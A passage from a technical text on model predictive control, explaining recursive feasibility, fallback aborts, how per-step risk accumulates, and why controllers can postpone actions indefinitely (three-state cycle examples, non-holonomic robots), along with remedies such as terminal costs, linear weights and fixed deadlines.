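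How reliable a stored plan is depends on why no new plan passed. If the solver ran out of time, the old plan is as reliable as before. If the system no longer behaves as the model predicted, the old plan may fail too, because it came from the same faulty model. Asadi and Sharma exclude this second case by assuming no disturbances and an exact full model.

The receding-constraint paper adds a second stage for systems whose safe set is only approximate. When no plan passes, the robot performs a safe abort, following its last good plan into the approximate safe set while a second processor computes a path from there to a standstill. The paper also relaxes the terminal condition. If the last plan entered the safe set at step $r$, some plan can now enter it at step $r-1$, so the controller requires only that and penalizes plans that end outside the set. Whenever a later state of the plan falls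 inside the set, the controller moves the requirement out to that state. The set then need not be invariant, as long as the robot can always return to it within N steps of leaving.

The paper tested five controllers on a simulated robot arm whose target was close to the limit of one joint. Each controller made 100 attempts with a window of 35 steps. The safety margin shrinks the approximate set so that the set is more likely to lie inside the true one.

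| Controller | Completed | Aborted, failed (2% margin) | Aborted, failed (10% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe set | 69 | –, 31 | –, 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the set | 69 | –, 31 | –, 31 |
| Same penalty, with safe abort | 70 | 11, 19 | 22, 8 |
| Required to end in the set, with safe abort | 70 | 8, 22 | 21, 9 |
| Receding constraint, with safe abort | 77 | 18, 5 | 20, 3 |

The penalty alone prevented no failures. The fallback accounted for most of the reduction in failures, and the receding constraint reduced them further while completing more tasks. But the results for the receding constraint are somewhat optimistic. Planning takes an estimated 3.95 milliseconds, which fits into the 5-millisecond step, but the abort path must also be computed within one step, and that took up to 80 milliseconds. The receding-constraint paper assumes that computing it in time will become possible.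 The controllers that must end each plan in the set have 34 steps, or 170 milliseconds, to compute the abort path, and needed at most 130.

Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, extend the idea by solving up to 35 planning problems at once. Each requires the plan to enter the safe set at a different step, and the controller picks the solution that is in the set at the latest step. In 500 simulations per setting, the failure rate fell from 13.4 percent with a 2 percent margin to 1.8 percent with a 15 percent margin. With the larger margin, the arm completed 11.6 percentage points more tasks than with the receding constraint, at nearly the same failure rate. Most of the benefit remained with a few processors.

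The safe abort itself was much less reliable, failing in 91 percent of attempts with the 2 percent margin and in 37 percent with the 15 percent margin. Fontanari and colleagues found that with the small margin the parallel controller started its aborts closer to the joint limit, where there was less room to stop. They also assumed that the abort path could be computed in 5 milliseconds, and they did not model disturbances. A designer who relies on a fallback should test it from the states where the system will need it, which are likely to be the worst ones.

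Model predictive shielding runs such a test at every step while the system operates, checking that a fixed backup policy can still bring the system to a small safe set. Nobody has to prove beforehand that the policy always works, but finding a policy that works from enough states is about as hard as finding a large safe set.

### When each check has a small chance of failing

Many systems face disturbances that have no useful bound, so their designers accept a small probability of failure. Stochastic MPC, for example, commonly allows the system to break a constraint with a low probability. A failure probability that looks negligible at one check can add up to a large one over many checks.

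Suppose a check passes a step that leads to harm with probability 1 in 10,000, and that failures at different checks are independent. The probability of at least one failure in 10,000 checks is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

If each check independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent after 1,000 checks and more than 99.99 percent after 100,000. The robot arm above plans every 5 milliseconds, so it reaches 10,000 checks in 50 seconds. The satellite, at ten checks a second, takes about 17 minutes, and a system that checks once a day takes 27 years. Judging a failure rate per check therefore requires knowing how many checks there will be. To keep the total risk over 10,000 checks at 1 percent, the risk per check has to be about one in a million.

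Failures are often not independent. If the only way to fail is a fault that was in the model from the beginning and affects every check alike, then either all the checks fail or none do, and the total risk stays at 1 in 10,000. At the other extreme, if no two failures can happen in the same run, the risks add up, and after 10,000 checks a failure is certain. Even without independence, the probability of getting through $n$ checks is at least $(1-p)^n$ if the risk at each check is at most $p$ whatever has happened so far.

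The long-run risk also depends on whether the stated risk refers to the next step or to the whole window. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 over a window of 20 steps, spread evenly, each step carries about 1 in 200,000, and the risk over 10,000 executed steps is about 5 percent. But a check on the whole window doesn't ensure that the risk is spread evenly. All of it could lie in the first step, the one the system carries out, and then the risk over 10,000 executed steps is 63 percent again.

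For any fixed $p$ above zero, $(1-p)^n$ falls towards zero as $n$ grows, so with independent failures the system will eventually fail. A lasting guarantee requires risks that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small. If the risk at the $k$-th check is 1 in 10,000 divided by $k^2$, the total stays below 1 in 6,000 however many checks there are. Such a shrinking risk might be realistic for a system that comes to rest somewhere safe, but hardly for one that keeps working under the same conditions.

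The proof of recursive feasibility also fails if disturbances are unbounded, because a large enough disturbance can put the system in a state from which no plan passes. The designer has to decide in advance what the system should do in such a state.

### The tank with a five-step clean-up

In the tank with L = 5 and N = 3, a terminal condition makes up for the short window. The largest invariant set contains the states where no clean-up is under way and the stock is at most 6, and the states where a clean-up is under way and will finish before the stock goes above 10. The system can stay in this set by waiting when the stock is 5 or below and by starting a clean-up when it is 6. A clean-up in the set ends with the stock at 0, which is also in the set.

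The planner still dislikes cleaning and picks the latest start that passes:

| Stock now | Stock after three steps of waiting | Plan chosen | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6 or below: passes | wait, wait, wait | wait |
| 4 | 7: fails | wait, wait, clean | wait |
| 5 | 8: fails | wait, clean, clean | wait |
| 6 | 9: fails | clean, clean, clean | start cleaning |

At stock 6, a plan that waits for one step and then cleans would take the stock through 7, 8 and 9. The original check would pass this plan, but the terminal condition rejects it because the clean-up would still have three steps to go and the stock would reach 11 before the clean-up finished. The system therefore has to start cleaning at 6, and the stock peaks at 10.

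The window no longer has to be as long as the lead time. Even a one-step window would force the clean-up to start at 6, because waiting leads to 7, which is outside the set. But the designer still has to know the lead time to work out the set. If the clean-up really takes six steps, the stock reaches 11 as before.

If the planner breaks down just after the check at stock 4, the stored plan is to wait once more and then start cleaning. The system follows it, the terminal controller finishes the clean-up, and the stock again peaks at 10.

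### Safe, but not necessarily finished

Recursive feasibility keeps a system safe, but it doesn't make the system finish its task. A robot arm that aborts its task and stands still forever satisfies every constraint. Of the 100 runs with the receding constraint and the smaller margin, 18 ended that way.

The same is true of a task that every plan must contain. Monday's plan for the pump was to replace the seal on Wednesday. If the system dropped the first day of that plan and kept the rest, as in the proof, the seal would be replaced on time. The proof guarantees that this plan is still available on Tuesday, but the planner can choose another that passes, such as one that replaces the seal on Thursday.

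## Why a controller can stay safe and wait forever

The planner in the pump example planned the repair only because a rule required it. A controller can also put off an action that its own cost function favours, without breaking any constraint. Control theorists have found this in a system with three states, where every plan contains the action but always at a later step, and in wheeled robots, where the best plan may contain no action at all.

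### Three states and four moves

The three-state example comes from Müller and Grüne (2016), in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints for optimal periodic behavior*. The version below, with specific numbers, is from Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*. The states are −1, 0 and 1, and the controller has four possible moves:

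| Move | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stay at −1 | 1 |
| Go from −1 to 0 | 1 |
| Go from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Go from 1 to 0 | 1.5 |

The system starts at −1, and the controller minimises the total cost of the next N steps, with no terminal condition. Going to 0 and then alternating between 0 and 1 gives the lowest long-run cost, 1.5 every two steps, or 0.75 per step. Staying at −1 costs 1 per step. Since leaving costs no more than staying, delaying gains nothing in the long run. Over 100 steps, leaving at once costs 74.5 and never leaving costs 100.

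With N = 3, the controller has four plans to choose from:

| Plan | Cost of each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 1, 0, 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wait one step, then go | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Wait two steps, then go | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Wait all three steps | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The controller chooses to wait one step and then go. It carries out the first step, the wait, and is then at −1 again with the same four plans and costs, so it waits again and never leaves. Each plan has a predicted average cost of 0.67 per step, which is lower than any controller can achieve in the long run, but the executed path costs 1 per step.

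The controller waits because of the 1.5 charge for returning from 1 to 0. If it goes at once, that charge falls on the third step, inside the window, but if it waits one step first, the plan ends at state 1 and the charge falls just after the window. This is another example of Berliner's horizon effect, except that the controller wastes a step where the chess program sacrificed a pawn.

The controller is safe in the sense of recursive feasibility. Every state is permitted and has at least one permitted move, so there is always a plan that passes.

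### Why no odd window helps

A slightly shorter or longer window solves the problem, but an even longer one brings it back:

| N | Go at once | Wait one step | Wait two steps | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | go |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | wait |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | go |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | wait |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | go |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 6 | wait |

To see that this continues forever, write an odd window as N = 2m + 1, with m at least 1. Going at once costs 1 and leaves 2m steps, enough for m full laps between 0 and 1. Waiting one step and then going costs 2 and leaves 2m − 1 steps, enough for m − 1 laps and one more free move from 0 to 1. The totals are

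$$1+1.5m \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2+1.5(m-1)=0.5+1.5m .$$

Waiting first has a lower cost than going at once by 0.5, whatever m is. With a window of 1,001 steps, the cost is 750.5 for waiting first and 751 for going at once, so the controller still waits. With an even window, the plan that goes at once is the one that ends at state 1, and it has a lower cost than every plan that waits.

This makes the fault easy to miss in testing. The system would never leave with a window of 51 steps, but an engineer who tried only windows of 10, 20 and 50 steps would see it leave at once every time and might conclude that any long window works.

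The saving that causes the delay can also be tiny compared with the loss. Suppose the return from 1 to 0 costs r instead of 1.5. Waiting then saves r − 1 in every window of odd length 3 or more. In the long run, however, waiting costs 1 per step, while alternating between 0 and 1 costs r/2. For any r between 1 and 2, the controller therefore waits even though leaving would cost less in the long run. If r is 1.01, each plan saves only 0.01 by waiting, but the controller incurs a cost of 1 per step instead of 0.505.

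This kind of failure depends on the system running best in a cycle. Schwenkel and colleagues explain that if the system runs best at a single steady state, a long enough window brings the average cost as close to the optimum as the designer likes, under certain technical conditions. On a cycle, a plan's total cost depends on where the plan ends, and wasting the first step can lower that total by letting the plan end at a better point. The three-state system is artificial, but cycles are common in practice. Water networks and heating systems follow the daily rhythm of prices and temperatures, and some chemical reactors produce more when run in cycles than when run steadily.

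Schwenkel and colleagues get the system moving by giving the steps of each plan linearly decreasing weights, and Müller and Grüne do it by carrying out several steps of each plan before planning again.

### When every plan has to end on the best cycle

A terminal constraint requiring every plan to end on the best cycle would not help the three-state controller, because its plans already end there. The constraint would stop a controller from planning to stay where it is, but this one never planned to stay.

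*Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2020) gives a variant in which the constraint is explicit. The states are now 0, 1 and 2, and the best cycle alternates between 1 and 2. Staying at 0 costs 1, going from 0 to 1 costs nothing, and going from 1 to 2 costs 1 + ε, where ε is small and positive. Each plan must end in a state on some repeating cycle. The controller chooses this cycle along with the plan and adds the cost of one lap to the plan's cost.

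The system starts at 0 with N = 2, and the controller correctly chooses the best cycle. Two plans reach it in time:

- Go to 1 and then to 2, at a cost of 0 + 1 + ε.
- Wait one step and then go to 1, at a cost of 1 + 0.

The lap adds the same amount to both, so waiting gives a total cost that is lower by ε. The controller waits, is still at 0, and stays there forever at a cost of 1 per step, even though moving has zero cost.

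A longer window doesn't necessarily help either. In any even window, the plan that goes at once contains (N − 2)/2 full laps and one extra step from 1 to 2. The plan that waits first contains the same number of laps and one step of waiting, so the difference is still ε.

The proof of recursive feasibility shows why the constraint doesn't make the system move. After the first wait, the rest of the old plan is to go to 1. Adding the next step along the cycle gives a plan that goes to 1 and then to 2, and this plan passes the check, as the proof shows it must. But another plan that passes has an objective value lower by ε and starts with another wait, so the controller chooses that one. A terminal constraint that only ensures feasibility restricts where a plan ends, so the controller can put off the first useful step as long as the plan still ends in the right place.

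Köhler and colleagues show only that the long-run average cost of this scheme is no higher than the highest cost of any single step on the cycle, which is 1 + ε. A controller that waits forever has a cost of 1 per step, so it meets this guarantee. The guarantee is much stronger when the best operation is a steady state, because a steady state repeats a single step, and its highest step cost is therefore also its average. A scheme that works well for steady states can therefore fail when a designer extends it to cycles.

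An older kind of constraint requires each plan to return to its starting state. At 0, this excludes every plan that leaves, because the system can't come back, so the system stays at 0.

### A robot that stands still

Wheeled robots can also get stuck when no constraint blocks them. A robot with two separately driven wheels on one axle can drive forwards and backwards and turn on the spot, but it can't slide sideways. To move ten centimetres to its left, it has to manoeuvre, as a driver does when parking. Engineers call such vehicles non-holonomic.

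The usual stage cost for steering a vehicle to a target is quadratic:

$$\ell(x,u)=x^{\mathsf T}Qx+u^{\mathsf T}Ru .$$

Here $x$ is the vehicle's deviation from the target position and orientation, $u$ is the input, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight deviation and effort, respectively. Only the target state has zero penalty, so every moment spent elsewhere adds to the total. Even so, in some cases no window is long enough to make moving to the target worthwhile.

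Worthmann and Müller (2017), in *Quadratic costs do not always work in MPC*, proved that this is false for the two-wheeled robot when there is no terminal condition. Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles*, extended the proof to a wider class that includes cars and robots pulling trailers. However long the window is, there are starting positions, some arbitrarily close to the target, from which standing still for the whole window is the unique best plan. The robot stands still for the first part of the plan, and the controller then solves the same problem again.

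### Why moving doesn't pay

Rosenfelder and colleagues study vehicles that move according to $\dot x=G(x)u$. The columns of $G(x)$ are the directions in which the vehicle can move from $x$, and it stays put when the input is zero. The starting positions that cause trouble satisfy

$$x_0^{\mathsf T}Q\,G(x_0)=0 .$$

The deviation cost $x^{\mathsf T}Qx$ changes at the rate $2x^{\mathsf T}QG(x)u$, so the condition means that no input immediately reduces it. For example, a robot may have the right orientation but be directly to one side of its target, with each kind of deviation weighted separately. Driving moves it at right angles to the direction of the target, and turning gives it the wrong orientation, so neither brings it closer at first.

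The first part of the proof comes down to comparing effort with benefit. With a window of length $T$, standing still passes the test at time $t$ if every input satisfies

$$u^{\mathsf T}Ru\;\ge\;(T-t)\,\big(-2x_0^{\mathsf T}QG(x_0)u\big).$$

The left side is the cost of the effort. The right side is the rate at which the input reduces the deviation cost, multiplied by the time remaining. A longer window normally increases the benefit, but under the condition above the rate is zero however much time is left, so a longer window adds nothing.

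This test covers only the immediate effect of an input, but a complete manoeuvre can reduce the sideways error even if its first movement doesn't. The second part of the proof shows that such manoeuvres aren't worth making if the robot starts close enough to the target.

A rough calculation shows why closeness matters. To shift sideways by a small distance y, the robot has to turn through some angle and drive some distance, and the two multiplied together must come to about y. It could, for example, make each of them about √y. If all the weights are 1 and the manoeuvre takes about a second, the squared penalties come to roughly y for the turn and y for the drive, or 2y in total. Removing the error saves y² per second afterwards. The manoeuvre therefore pays for itself after about 2/y seconds:

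| Sideways error | Time for the manoeuvre to pay for itself |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 20 seconds |
| 1 cm | 200 seconds |
| 1 mm | 33 minutes |

A longer window lets the robot correct smaller errors, but however long the window is, some errors are too small to be worth correcting within it. A robot that could slide sideways wouldn't have this problem, because the effort of a small slide grows with the square of its length, while the benefit grows in proportion to its length. The benefit of a short enough slide therefore always exceeds the effort.

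### Simulations and a hardware test

For the two-wheeled robot, the condition consists of two equations in three unknowns, so the positions that satisfy it exactly form curves, and a robot placed at random would almost never start on one. But the controller can bring the robot to such a position itself. Errors in forward distance and orientation are easy to correct, so the controller tends to remove them and leave the sideways error.

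In *Model Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots without Stabilizing Constraints and Costs*, Worthmann, Mehrez and colleagues saw a simulated robot stop short in this way before there was a proof. They placed it 10 centimetres to the side of its target, facing the right way, and used a window of 37 steps of 0.25 seconds each. They compared the quadratic cost with a tailored cost that uses fourth powers for most terms but squares the sideways error, so that this error counts for more than the others close to the target. Both controllers brought the robot close to the target, but only the one with the tailored cost got it there. With the quadratic cost, the cost of the best plan stopped falling after about 12 steps. The robot started far enough away that some manoeuvring lowered its total cost over the window, and it presumably stopped when correcting the remaining error would no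 longer have done so.

The vehicle can always stand still in this problem, so the controller always has a feasible plan. As in the three-state example, recursive feasibility holds but does not ensure that the vehicle reaches its target.

Worthmann and colleagues also examined the total cost of the best plan divided by the lowest possible cost of a single step from the starting position. A robot that stands still for N steps incurs that cost N times, so the ratio is N. For the robot to reach its target reliably, the ratio must stay below a fixed bound for every window length and starting position. They tried sideways errors of 10 centimetres, 1 centimetre and 1 millimetre. The ratio stayed bounded with the tailored cost, but with the quadratic cost it grew without apparent limit as the error shrank. They conjectured that no quadratic cost could meet the requirement.

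Rosenfelder and colleagues compared quadratic costs with tailored ones on more complicated vehicles:

| Vehicle | Starting position | Window | Result with tailored cost | Result with quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (simulated) | 20 cm to the side | 15 seconds | sideways error under a billionth of a millimetre after 15 seconds | never started moving |
| Robot with two trailers (simulated) | 40 cm behind, 20 cm to the side | 20 seconds | sideways error under 0.2 mm after 15 seconds | stopped making progress before the target |
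| Robot with one trailer (hardware) | 30 cm to the side | 15 seconds | position error under 0.5 mm after about 20 seconds | came practically to rest with the trailer 34 degrees off |

With the tailored cost, the real robot reversed a long way to correct the sideways error. It may not always become this accurate in the same time, and the 34 degrees depend on the chosen weights and window. But the hardware test is good evidence that the problem doesn't require a perfectly chosen starting position, because the researchers could place the robot only to within 3 millimetres and about 2 degrees.

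Rosenfelder and colleagues point out that the machine here stops slightly short of its target because of the cost function. Engineers usually attribute this kind of error to an inaccurate model, an outside disturbance or a motor that doesn't respond to small commands, but improving the model or replacing the motors wouldn't fix it in this case.

### Two mechanisms of waiting

In both the three-state system and the robot, the controller chooses its action from the current state alone, and waiting leaves that state unchanged. If the controller waits once, it will therefore wait forever unless something outside it changes the situation. In the first version of the tank, the waiting ended because the sludge kept rising until no plan without a clean-up passed verification.

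The three-state controller always plans to move at the next step, and the benefit of moving outweighs the penalty within the window. The plan is good, but the controller waits forever because it keeps replacing the plan before making the move. If an operator switched off replanning and let the current plan run, the system would reach the cycle in two steps. An agent that never presses a button because it always expects to press it later is stuck in a similar way.

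The stationary robot never plans to move, because every manoeuvre that fits in the window has a higher total cost than standing still. Each plan is to stand still until the window ends, so switching off replanning would make no difference. Neither would carrying out more steps of each plan before replanning, although that can free the three-state system. The plan itself has to change, for example through a cost function that penalises small sideways errors more heavily.

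A longer window also affects the two systems differently. In the three-state system, adding one step to an odd window eliminates the postponement, but adding two steps has no effect. For the robot, each extension may make somewhat smaller errors worth correcting, but some errors will always be too small to be worth it.

A badly chosen fix can turn one mechanism into the other. The plans for the tank originally contained no clean-up, and once a rule required every plan to include one, each new plan scheduled it for later.

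## Forcing the postponed task to be completed

The three-state controller incurs a cost of 1 at every step, yet its best plan still has a cost of 2 at every check. If it were making progress, the remaining cost would shrink. Control engineers therefore require the cost of the best plan to fall, from one check to the next, by at least the stage cost just incurred.

### A bound on the delay

Let $V(x)$ be the cost of the best plan from state $x$, and suppose that no stage cost is negative, so that $V$ is never negative either. The condition is

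$$V(x_{k+1})\le V(x_k)-\ell(x_k,u_k),$$

where the states and inputs are those of the executed path. When we add up these inequalities for the first n steps, the intermediate values of $V$ cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)\;\le\;V(x_0)-V(x_n)\;\le\;V(x_0).$$

If V starts at 20 and each waiting step lowers it by at least 2, there can be at most 10 waiting steps. This limit holds even if the steps aren't consecutive, so alternating between work and waiting doesn't avoid it. V is then a progress measure, which control engineers call a Lyapunov function.

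*Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) relaxes the condition, requiring V to fall by only a fraction α of the stage cost. The total cost of the executed path is then at most V(x₀)/α. With α = 0.5, the example allows 20 waiting steps instead of 10. V may also miss the required decrease for a while, as long as its total decrease catches up with the total requirement.

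Model errors weaken the bound because they can raise V between checks. If they add at most 0.5 to V at each step, V still falls by at least 1.5 per waiting step, and the system can wait at most 13 times. If they can add 2 or more, the number of waits has no bound.

The argument also works only if waiting has a cost. Suppose that replacing the pump's seal costs 100, a day of running on the worn seal costs nothing, and ending the window with a worn seal costs 500. Every best plan then includes the replacement and costs 100, whichever day the replacement is scheduled for. V is therefore 100 on both Monday and Tuesday. This satisfies the condition, because Monday's stage cost was zero and so V didn't have to fall. The seal can stay worn forever. If a day on the worn seal costs 2 instead, the best plan is to replace it at once.

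A system that runs best in a cycle keeps incurring costs, so the sum above has no finite limit. Engineers then subtract the best long-run average from each stage cost and correct for the system's position in the cycle. In the three-state example, the average is 0.75, and a step of waiting counts as 0.25.

### What a terminal cost has to do

The proof of recursive feasibility drops the first step of the old plan and appends one step of the terminal controller κ. Dropping the first step saves $\ell(x_0,u_0)$. The appended step adds its own stage cost and changes the terminal cost from that of the old end state to that of the new one. V falls as required if the appended step adds nothing overall, which means that every state x in the terminal set satisfies

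$$V_f\big(f(x,\kappa(x))\big)\le V_f(x)-\ell(x,\kappa(x)).$$

The planner may choose another plan only if that plan's cost is no higher. The terminal cost therefore satisfies the same inequality at the end of the window that V must satisfy on the executed path.

Without a terminal cost, nothing offsets the cost of the step added when the window shifts. After the three-state controller has waited once, the rest of its plan is to go to 0 and then to 1, at a cost of 1. If the window had not shifted, V would have fallen from 2 to 1. But the shift adds the return from 1 to 0, which costs 1.5, so the old plan now costs 2.5, while a plan that waits again costs only 2.

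Adding a terminal charge between 0.5 and 1 for ending at state 1 makes the controller leave immediately for every window of two or more steps. In odd windows, the plan that waits first ends at state 1, so the charge must exceed 0.5 to outweigh what waiting saves. In even windows, the plan that goes at once ends there, so the charge must stay below 1. But the designer has to know the best cycle to find these limits, and Schwenkel and colleagues point out that the design has to be redone whenever the costs change.

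*Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (Grüne and Zanon, 2026) gives an example in which waiting adds no cost. The state follows $x_{k+1}=2x_k+u_k$ and the stage cost is $u_k^2$, so the state doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes. The best plan over any window is to do nothing. V is therefore always zero and satisfies the decrease condition, even though the state grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten steps.

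Grüne and Zanon show that a terminal cost of $ax^2$ brings the state back to zero for any positive $a$, if the window is long enough. The coefficient can be small because an ignored error doubles at each step, so over a window of $N$ steps it grows by a factor of $2^N$ and its terminal cost by a factor of $4^N$. With $a = 0.01$, the state still grows by about 31 percent per step under a four-step window, but shrinks by about 16 percent per step under a five-step window. This works only because neglect makes the problem worse. If a worn seal gets no worse when left alone, its terminal cost is the same for every window length, and a longer window gives no extra reason to act.

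A rough terminal cost may also bring the system only close to its target, which is not enough for a valve that has to shut completely. In a nonlinear variant of the example, Grüne and Zanon used $2x^2$ as the terminal cost, and the state settled near the target, closer with a window of five steps than with three. It reached the target once they added a linear term with the right slope.

### When a longer window is enough

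A designer can sometimes do without a terminal cost. In *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity*, Coron, Grüne and Worthmann (2019) assume that the best plan for a window of any length costs at most γℓ, where ℓ is the cost of the cheapest single step from the current state and γ is a constant. This assumption, which they call cost controllability, guarantees that some window is long enough. A rough argument shows what length is enough, assuming that the system can't run into a dead end.

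1. The best plan costs at most γℓ, and its first step costs at least ℓ. The other N − 1 steps together cost at most (γ − 1)ℓ.
2. At least one of them costs no more than (γ − 1)ℓ/(N − 1).
3. At the next check, the system could follow the old plan up to that cheap step and then switch to the best plan from there. The new part would cost at most γ times as much as the cheap step.

V therefore falls by at least the stage cost just incurred, less γ(γ − 1)ℓ/(N − 1). In terms of Pannek and Worthmann's fraction,

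$$\alpha\;\ge\;1-\frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)}{N-1}.$$

With γ = 5, this argument needs a window of more than 21 steps to guarantee any fall, and 41 steps to guarantee α = 0.5. Sharper arguments prove such guarantees with shorter windows, and Pannek and Worthmann note that many systems behave well with windows shorter than the theory requires. The drawback of a long window is computing time, which grows rapidly with N.

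The wheeled robot with a quadratic cost has no such γ, because correcting a sideways error costs more, relative to one step of standing still, as the error gets smaller. Coron and colleagues prove that no window length works for a simplified version of the robot.

Their remedy is to choose the exponents in the cost function according to how each quantity scales. A sideways shift comes from a turn multiplied by a drive, so it scales as the square of either. If $x_2$ is the sideways position, the cost for their example is

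$$\ell(x,u)=x_1^4+x_2^2+x_3^4+u_1^4+u_2^4 .$$

To remove a sideways error y, the robot still turns by about √y and drives about √y. But with fourth powers, the penalty for this maneuver is now about y², the same order as the penalty for the error. The ratio of the two penalties stays bounded, so a long enough window brings the robot to its target.

The recipe starts from an approximation of the system near the target, so for more complicated systems the guarantee may hold only there. It also requires a particular form of cost function, so an operator who wants to minimise energy use can't simply use the energy bill as the cost function.

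### Changing the weights at the end of the window

The three-state controller waits because of where its window happens to end. Schwenkel and colleagues reduce this effect by giving later steps less weight. The step at position k, counting from zero, gets the weight (N − k)/N. With N = 3 the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3:

| Plan | Cost of each step | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 1, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 |
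| Wait one step, then go | 1, 1, 0 | 1.67 |
| Wait two steps, then go | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

The controller now goes at once. The weighted total is the average of a plan's cumulative costs after one, two and three steps. These costs are 1, 1 and 2.5 for going at once, and 1, 2 and 2 for waiting first. An unweighted controller compares only the last figures, 2.5 and 2, so it waits. In a long window, the advantage of going at once settles at 0.25, which equals the cost of a waiting step minus the long-run average cost per step.

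An exponential discount wouldn't have the same effect as linear weights, whose sum, (N + 1)/2, grows without limit as the window gets longer. If each step counts for 90 percent of the one before, the weights never add up to more than 10, so the loss from reaching the best cycle can outweigh the benefit of being on it, however long the window is.

Schwenkel and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated oscillator that runs best in a cycle of six steps. For windows of 15, 21, 27 steps and so on, the unweighted controller kept the system at its starting point forever. With linear weights, the system reached the best average cost for every window of 15 steps or more. The designer doesn't need to know the cycle or its length. However, the method only guarantees that the average cost approaches the best one as the window grows, and this requires technical assumptions about the system. The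 low weights also let the last part of each plan stray further from the cycle.

Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, instead give the end of the plan more weight. Their plan has N ordinary steps followed by a tail of M steps whose costs are multiplied by λ. They assume that close to the target, an M-step controller alone would make V fall by a fraction α of the stage cost. Choosing λ ≥ 1/α scales this fall to at least the full stage cost, so the tail acts as a terminal cost and there is no need to design one separately.

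This holds only if the ordinary part of the plan ends in the region close to the target, and no constraint requires that. Perez and colleagues show that a cheap enough plan must end there anyway. Let d be the least that a step outside the region can cost, and β the highest tail cost, before weighting, inside it. If a best plan doesn't end in the region, it never enters it at all. It then costs at least d at each of the N steps and more than λβ in the tail. So whenever the best plan costs at most

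$$Nd+\lambda\beta,$$

it ends in the region, V falls by the full stage cost, and the same holds at the next check. A larger λ extends the guarantee to more starting states, but the total cost of the executed path can be up to λ times the best possible.

A larger λ also loosens the bound on the delay. In the paper's numerical example, N is 10, d is 0.0111 and β is 2.8828. With the smallest permitted λ, about 1.31, the system can spend at most 351 steps outside the region. With λ = 10,000, the largest value plotted, the limit is about 2.6 million steps. The system will probably reach the region far sooner, but the guarantee no longer rules out a very long delay.

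A weighted tail would be the wrong choice for the three-state controller, because the method assumes a resting state with zero cost and this system has none. If the last two of the controller's three steps are weighted by λ, going at once has a total cost of 1 + 1.5λ and waiting first has a total cost of 1 + λ, so the advantage of waiting grows with λ.

### Holding the system to its earlier plan

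Müller and Grüne stop the three-state controller from postponing by having it carry out as many steps of each plan as the best cycle contains. The designer therefore has to know the cycle's length, and the system still wastes the first step. In the oscillator simulation of Schwenkel and colleagues, this scheme reached the best average cost with windows of 11 steps or more, while linear weights needed longer windows. For most window lengths, however, it incurred more cost before reaching that average.

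Pannek and Worthmann let the controller determine how many steps of its plan to carry out. It computes a plan and checks whether V will have fallen enough after one step. If not, it checks two steps, then three. They tried this on a small linear system with a three-step window and 128 starting positions. V didn't fall over one step from some of the positions, but it fell over two steps from all of them. If no number of steps below N is enough, the controller needs another remedy, such as a longer window.

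While the system carries out several steps, it doesn't react to new information, which can be dangerous if the model is inaccurate. Pannek and Worthmann therefore compute a new plan at every step, but adopt it only if V will still fall by the required amount by the end of the original stretch. The new plan may be slightly worse than the old one. From one starting position, the old plan would have brought V from 5.110 to 2.828, and the controller accepted a new plan that brought it to 2.835. From another, where V started at 4.081, the new plan brought it to 0.963, whereas the old plan would have brought it to 1.227.

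A stricter rule accepts a new plan only if it improves on the remaining part of the old one. Monday's plan schedules the pump repair for Wednesday, so Tuesday's check rejects any plan that delays it until Thursday. Once the first plan sets a date, later plans can only move it earlier.

The rule works only if it compares the plans over the steps left in the old plan. After the first wait, the three-state controller's plan has two steps left, which cost 1. A new plan that waits again costs 2 over those two steps, so the check rejects it. If the designer instead extends the old plan by a step to fill the new window, the old plan costs 2.5 and the new one costs 2, so the check accepts the new plan and the controller waits forever.

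Sometimes a delay is justified, for instance because the new seal hasn't arrived. A strict rule would still reject the later date, so in practice the rule needs exceptions. Each exception sets a new date, so without a limit on exceptions, the repair can again be postponed forever.

Here is how these methods, apart from the tailored cost, do on the two examples:

| Method | Three-state controller, N = 3 | Wheeled robot with a quadratic cost |
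|---|---|---|
| Longer window | works only if N becomes even | leaves small errors |
| Terminal cost | works with a charge between 0.5 and 1 | leaves small errors if it is also quadratic |
| Linear weights | works | leaves small errors |
| Weighted tail | makes waiting more attractive | leaves small errors |
| Two steps of each plan | works after one wasted step | no effect |
| New plan must improve on the old | works until the system reaches the cycle | no effect |

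The last two methods can't help the robot because its old plan is to stand still. The others only multiply costs by fixed factors without changing the exponents, so when the error is small enough, standing still has a lower cost regardless of the factors.

### Deadlines that don't move

A fixed deadline, such as "clean the tank by step 50", prevents the endless postponement that "clean the tank within three steps of now" allows. In the tank example with no sludge limit, a clean-up takes one step and the planner always schedules it as late as the rule allows. With a three-step window and a deadline at step 50, the first 47 checks pass without a clean-up in the plan. Check 48 covers steps 48 to 50, so its plan must include a clean-up, which the planner schedules for step 50. At check 50, no later step would meet the deadline, so the system cleans the tank.

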